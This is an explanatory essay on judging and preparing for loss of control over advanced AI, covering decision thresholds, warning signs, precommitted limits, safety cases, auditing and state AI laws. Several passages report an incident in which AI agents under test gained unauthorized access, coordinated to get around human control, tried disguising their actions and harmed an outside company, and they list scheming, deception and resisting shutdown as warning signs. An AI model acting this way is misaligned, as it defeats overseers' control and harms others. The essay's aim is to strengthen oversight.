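People who can't agree on whether a system is out of control may still be able to agree on what to do. Let *p* be the probability that control has been lost, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss. If they act, they pay *F* whenever the system was controlled after all, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If they do nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper on average when

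*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The earlier shutdown rule, with its threshold of *C*/*H*, is a special case in which the loss is *C* for a false alarm and an extra *H* − *C* for a miss.

A person can act as if control is lost without believing that it is. Even if the chance of lost control is only 5 per cent, acting is still worthwhile, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. So someone who supports strict precautions may think they will probably prove unnecessary.

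### Warnings that are usually wrong

Suppose that 5 per cent of systems of some kind are out of control. A warning sign appears in 80 per cent of those, but also in 10 per cent of the systems that are working properly. Out of 1,000 systems:

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of control | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Under control | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The sign is right in 40 of the 135 cases where it appears, or about 30 per cent. The figure is this low because controlled systems are so much more common that the tenth of them showing the sign outnumber all the systems that are out of control. Many people expect a test that catches 80 per cent of problems to be right about 80 per cent of the time.

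Someone who has watched this sign for years could truthfully say that most of the alarms were false. If a false alarm means a loss of 1 and a missed case a loss of 20, they should still act on every alarm, because the 30 per cent chance that it is correct is far above the threshold for acting. The 40 correct alarms would prevent losses of 800. The 95 false alarms would lose 95 and the ten missed cases 200, for a total of 295, compared with 1,000 for never acting and 950 for treating every system as out of control.

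These two figures are close because the base rate of 5 per cent is only just above the threshold, so acting is already justified under the rule before anyone looks for the warning sign. When the sign is absent, the probability falls to about 1.2 per cent (10 out of 865), so people can safely leave most systems alone. The sign is useful here mainly for showing where precautions are unnecessary.

Nobody knows the base rate for advanced AI. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, which a single probability can hide. Its example is a die with a star on at least one side and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six.

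If the evidence about an AI system allows any probability from 1 to 30 per cent, a threshold of 4.8 per cent falls within that range, so the rule doesn't settle whether to act. One person may reasonably act on the high end while another waits for better evidence. If they have time, it would be better to look first for evidence that narrows the range.

### Agreeing on the evidence but not on the costs

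Two people who agree on the probability may still choose differently. If the warning sign appears in an AI system that dispatches a city's ambulances, two officials might both conclude that there is a 30 per cent chance it is out of control. The first thinks a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 4.8 per cent and she wants to switch the system off. The second points out that dispatchers working by telephone would be slower and some patients would die. He thinks a miss would be only twice as bad as a false alarm, so his threshold is 33 per cent and he would leave the system running.

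Neither has misread the evidence. At these odds, switching off is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm (95 divided by 40), so they need to discuss how much worse a miss would be. They may value patients' lives equally and disagree only about how much slower the telephones would be.

Similar differences affect the argument about advanced AI. Five of the podcast guests thought that superintelligent AI would help save humanity from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. If they are right, a false alarm that delayed it could lead to a great many deaths. Someone who expects little from AI beyond better software would think the same delay did little harm.

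People can also agree on what to do when their probability estimates are far apart. At the worried group's final estimate of 20 per cent, a precaution that would prevent the catastrophe is worthwhile if a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. At the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, a miss has to be about 830 times as bad, and human extinction might well be that much worse than a short delay. One sceptic in the debate thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. With large enough stakes, though, this reasoning could justify almost any precaution against almost any fear, and it assumes that the precaution would work, which is rarely certain.

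If the second official refuses to switch off the ambulance system, a colleague who sees only the refusal may think he is in denial. She can find out by asking how likely he thinks it is that the system is out of control. If he answers 30 per cent, he has recognised the danger as well as she has.

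## How misjudged control affects preparation for advanced AI

Governments and companies plan for advanced AI according to how much control they think they have. Those that feel secure tend to wait for problems to appear before dealing with them. Those that think they have already lost control may give up, or take measures that do more harm than the danger would.

### Noticing trouble and correcting it later

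Many plans for AI depend on noticing problems and fixing them as they arise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) proposed releasing increasingly capable systems gradually, so that people could learn from each one before the next. Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to fix many problems after they appear.

There is a good argument against writing detailed rules for AI early. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that Barkett and colleagues apply to AI. A technology is easiest to control while it is new, but people don't understand its effects until it is in wide use. Regulators who act early will therefore probably get some of the details wrong.

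People have to finish a correction before the damage becomes permanent. In July 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to notice unusual activity after its agents got back on the internet, and 10 days later it was still finding a version of the model to shut down. If the agents could have done permanent damage within two weeks, OpenAI would have noticed the activity but might not have stopped them in time. Chin and colleagues add that people may be unable to decide, or may act at the wrong moment. Someone who has never had to correct a system can easily leave these delays out of the plan.

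Learning from each release also misses dangers from unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A new law in New York covers this gap. Large developers must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

### Waiting for a warning shot

The head of one AI company told Stuart Russell that governments would not intervene effectively until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Gardels reports that the executive considered this the best case. In the worse case, governments would do nothing until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe.

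Anyone who relies on such a warning is assuming that it will come before the irreversible catastrophe and that governments will draw the right lesson from it. Suppose that AI disasters people can recover from are four times as likely as ones they can't. There is then an 80 per cent chance that the first disaster is survivable. If governments respond well half the time, the chance that the first disaster leads to an effective response is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. After a poor response they may get another warning, and counting all the later chances raises the total to about 67 per cent:

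0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67

This assumes a government that misread one disaster has an even chance of understanding the next. If it explains both away for the same reason, the total will be closer to 40 per cent. Even when the strategy works, at least one disaster has to happen first.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when a problem has their attention, a solution is ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. A disaster mainly provides the attention. Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, compared several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that a community of scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake preparation, while hurricanes had no comparable group and did less to change policy.

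Before the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act less than 17 months after the accident. The Act required new tankers to have double hulls, but this could not prevent the much larger spill in 2010, which came from a well under the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig. After a disaster, governments may fix its cause and remain exposed to a different kind of disaster.

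Chernobyl is a mixed precedent. Within five months of the explosion in April 1986, countries had agreed on a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. But the disaster followed warnings that had not led to a repair. *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type. It also describes 1983 tests at a Lithuanian plant that showed the emergency shutdown could briefly raise the reactor's power. Designers knew about this defect but had not corrected it by 1986, when pressing the shutdown button probably helped to destroy the Chernobyl reactor.

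The executive's prediction already looks too pessimistic in one respect, because California, New York and Illinois passed laws on advanced AI without waiting for a disaster. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. California's governor signed two more laws in September, but legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the attack can at most have helped existing proposals. The executive may still be right about *effective* intervention, because the state laws let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

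### Believing that control has already gone

A high estimate of the risk does not by itself justify giving up, though people who think control is lost may see no point in trying to regain it. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever its size. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent would expect it to fall by half a percentage point, while someone who puts it at 90 per cent would expect it to fall by nine points. The pessimist therefore has more reason to act, unless they also believe that no precaution works.

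This suggests that warnings should explain what people can do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 127 papers on messages that tried to frighten people into acting. The messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour, and worked better when they assured people that they could take the recommended action and that it would work. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. Many of the messages were about health, where a person can get vaccinated or stop smoking, so the results may not apply to citizens who cannot influence an AI company.

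Alarm can also lead to measures out of proportion to the danger. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations, and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. Officials could not know this in advance, and the shutdown may have prevented another accident. But they had to compare the danger of the reactors with the danger of going without them, as the officials running the ambulance system did.

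*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how states might deter one another from seizing control of advanced AI by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. A state that wrongly believed a rival was about to lose control of its AI could start a war by carrying out the threat. In the United States, proposals range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Whether a ban would be excessive depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do, so calling a ban alarmist is not enough to reject it. Officials who are unsure can favour measures that are easy to undo, such as a pause that ends on a fixed date unless renewed.

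### Limits fixed in advance

If people's standards drift as they get used to a danger, they can decide beforehand what result would make them stop. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome before collecting data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, 2 of 25 did. Treatments may also have become harder to improve, but the drop suggests that researchers had been choosing their standard of success after seeing the results.

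A fixed limit can create its own problems. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for the day if prices fell by 7 per cent. The rule halted trading twice in four days, and investors seemed to be rushing to sell before it took effect. Regulators suspended it that week. They had learned from experience that the rule was faulty, but a regulator who simply found it inconvenient could have given the same reason for suspending it.

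Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of whether a company can keep to limits it sets for itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards. The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds.

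In February 2026, however, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had fixed the limit in advance but also kept the power to change it, as NASA's managers had with their launch constraint. This looks like drift by the test Barkett and colleagues propose, because the new condition concerns competitors and not anything Anthropic had learned about its models' safety.

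Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause has a reasonable defence. If Anthropic paused alone and less careful companies carried on, the pause might not make anyone safer. The promise might then have been a mistake, and it was better to say so openly than to break it quietly. Anthropic also paused some high-risk training in the summer, after it had dropped the promise. But without a fixed limit, outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement at the time, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary. An agreement between companies, or a limit set by a government, would restrain rivals too and stop a company from changing the limit by itself.

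### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

NASA treated the shuttle's safe flights as proof that it was safe, and then asked engineers to prove otherwise. A safety case reverses this burden by requiring a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI developer might have to show that a model could not escape its sandbox, or that people would detect and stop it if it did. Barkett and colleagues similarly want each new generation of models to have its own evidence of safety, regardless of how earlier ones behaved.

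The US Navy has a strong record with a similar approach. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme requiring documented evidence that the parts keeping water out of a submarine meet the standard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, the *Scorpion*, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines also improved in other ways, which may explain part of the drop in losses. SUBSAFE covers a limited set of physical parts that inspectors can test, while nobody yet knows how to prove that an AI model will behave well in every situation.

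People can also produce a safety case without properly checking whether the system is safe. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had recently produced a safety case, but more than 40 per cent of the hazards in it were still unresolved. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that people had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. A safety case is meant to test that assumption. A reviewer who tries to prove that a system is dangerous, and has the power to reject the case, is more likely to find such gaps than one who checks that every section is complete.

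### Lists of warning signs

A list of warning signs can help people who might otherwise treat each new incident as a minor oddity. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose one for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Their seven signs are:

- scheming
- manipulation
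- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere
- gradual loss of alignment after deployment

They combine these signs with warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers repeated ones. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have broken down and corrections no longer work.

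Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published this scale five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack is a useful case for checking it. The agents were taking a test, which suggests level 1. But they also gained access without permission, worked together to get round human control, tried out ways to disguise their actions and harmed an outside company, which suggests level 4. A company that wanted reassurance could defend the lower level. The list makes the evidence harder to overlook, but someone still has to decide whether a test that damages a real company belongs at level 1.

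People also have to act on the signs. The MERIT study (2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to carry on as usual or to introduce an emergency team, which staff were to call when a patient showed any of a fixed list of danger signs. The hospitals with teams did not have significantly fewer cardiac arrests or unexpected deaths. One possible reason is that staff often failed to call the team when a patient showed one of the signs.

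Surgical safety checklists are another medical example of how a useful list can lose its effect. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals introduced one. But David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths across 101 hospitals in Ontario after the province told all its hospitals to use them. The early results may have been too optimistic, or staff who had not chosen the checklist may have filled it in without changing what they did.

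### Reports that people can make safely

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on this kind of warning. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could punish them. In most cases, someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days avoids an FAA penalty. People have sent in about two million reports. Air travel has become much safer since 1976, but for many other reasons too, and nobody can say how many accidents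 the reports prevented.

Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. It would address structural secrecy, because an engineer could report a warning directly instead of relying on each level of management to pass it up. It might also have helped other developers check before July 2026 whether agents were using shared software as a message board. But a growing number of reports may show only that people are more willing to report, and a regulator that receives thousands can file them without learning anything. Staff may also doubt that removing their names would keep them anonymous, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI, whereas aviation has many pilots doing similar jobs.

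### Outside investigators and auditors

An organisation that judges its own safety may repeat the assumptions that led it into danger. Barkett and colleagues want AI to have an equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates air accidents independently of the FAA and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. Such a body could have examined, for example, why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

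There is good experimental evidence that auditors' independence matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories and changed the rules for some of them, so that auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that their measurements might be repeated. These auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, but auditors paid by the developers they audit would have much the same incentive to please their clients.

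Auditors can also lose their independence by coming to share the outlook of the people they audit. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Working there every day lets evaluators see much more than visitors can, but it may also make them less independent. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision in 2009 and concluded that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Moving evaluators between companies regularly could reduce this problem, though they would then know each company less well.

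Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests insurers as another outside check. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can lose only a tenth of that amount, so it has too little reason to be careful. An insurer could charge it more upfront for taking larger risks. Trout thinks this is most useful for rare catastrophes, about which company founders are likely to be overconfident. But insurance also makes customers less careful, and insurers have sometimes encouraged box-ticking or charged too little in order to win business. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund this research. No insurer could pay for human extinction, so insurance can at best discourage the smaller failures that might lead to it.

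### Making doubt easier to express

If people stay calm because everyone else seems calm, they need a way to raise doubts without looking foolish. In a pre-mortem, team members imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. Nobody has to admit to being worried, because everyone is expected to give reasons.

Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lowering confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but the study did not show that pre-mortems made people better at predicting whether a plan would fail.

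A single open dissenter can make people much less likely to go along with a group's mistake. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the group only about a quarter as often. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a sincere dissenter led people to think more originally than someone playing devil's advocate did. If an AI company appoints a person to object at every meeting, colleagues may learn to ignore the objections.

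Barkett and colleagues recommend that staff be able to record a safety objection, get a written answer, and take the matter to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release the product. The engineers at Thiokol had already put their concerns in writing, but they also needed those concerns to reach someone who was not under pressure to launch on schedule.

### What the law requires

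By December 2026, some of these remedies were law, but others depended on companies keeping their promises. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table's sources are Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

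| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Developers must publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Yes | No | Yes, with anonymous internal reporting |

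New York's deadline starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, even if it has not finished investigating. A company that fails to recognise an incident from its own evidence could therefore miss the deadline and break the law, but the deadline cannot ensure that the company recognises the incident in time. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get round controls. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a test, so it might not have counted as a critical incident there.

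The laws set no common limit on risk, so each developer chooses its own and can change it later. But National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that large developers in New York will have to publish any important change to their safety plan, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, but it would have to do so publicly.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check. Its law requires developers to hire independent auditors screened for conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor, which was part of the problem in Gujarat. Illinois also requires companies to update staff every month on concerns that staff have reported anonymously, and to give directors a summary every quarter. That could help a warning reach directors, if the summary keeps the details that make the warning alarming.

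California regulates who may audit AI but does not require developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The state's governor has asked experts to consider placing government-approved evaluators inside AI companies and developing a verified "kill switch".

New York will keep incident reports confidential, but unlike NASA in the aviation system, the office that receives them can pass them to the attorney general. The office will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2028. This protects trade secrets and security, but other developers may not learn enough to prevent the same failures.

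Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice describes how they can comply, but signing it is voluntary. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

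*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei's and Altman's promises about embedded evaluators are also voluntary.

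The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would originally have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive. The technology industry prefers a single national standard because companies would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a federal proposal to block state rules for three years, because AI could change so much in that time. New York's law instead requires its regulator to report every year from 2028 and recommend any changes the law needs.
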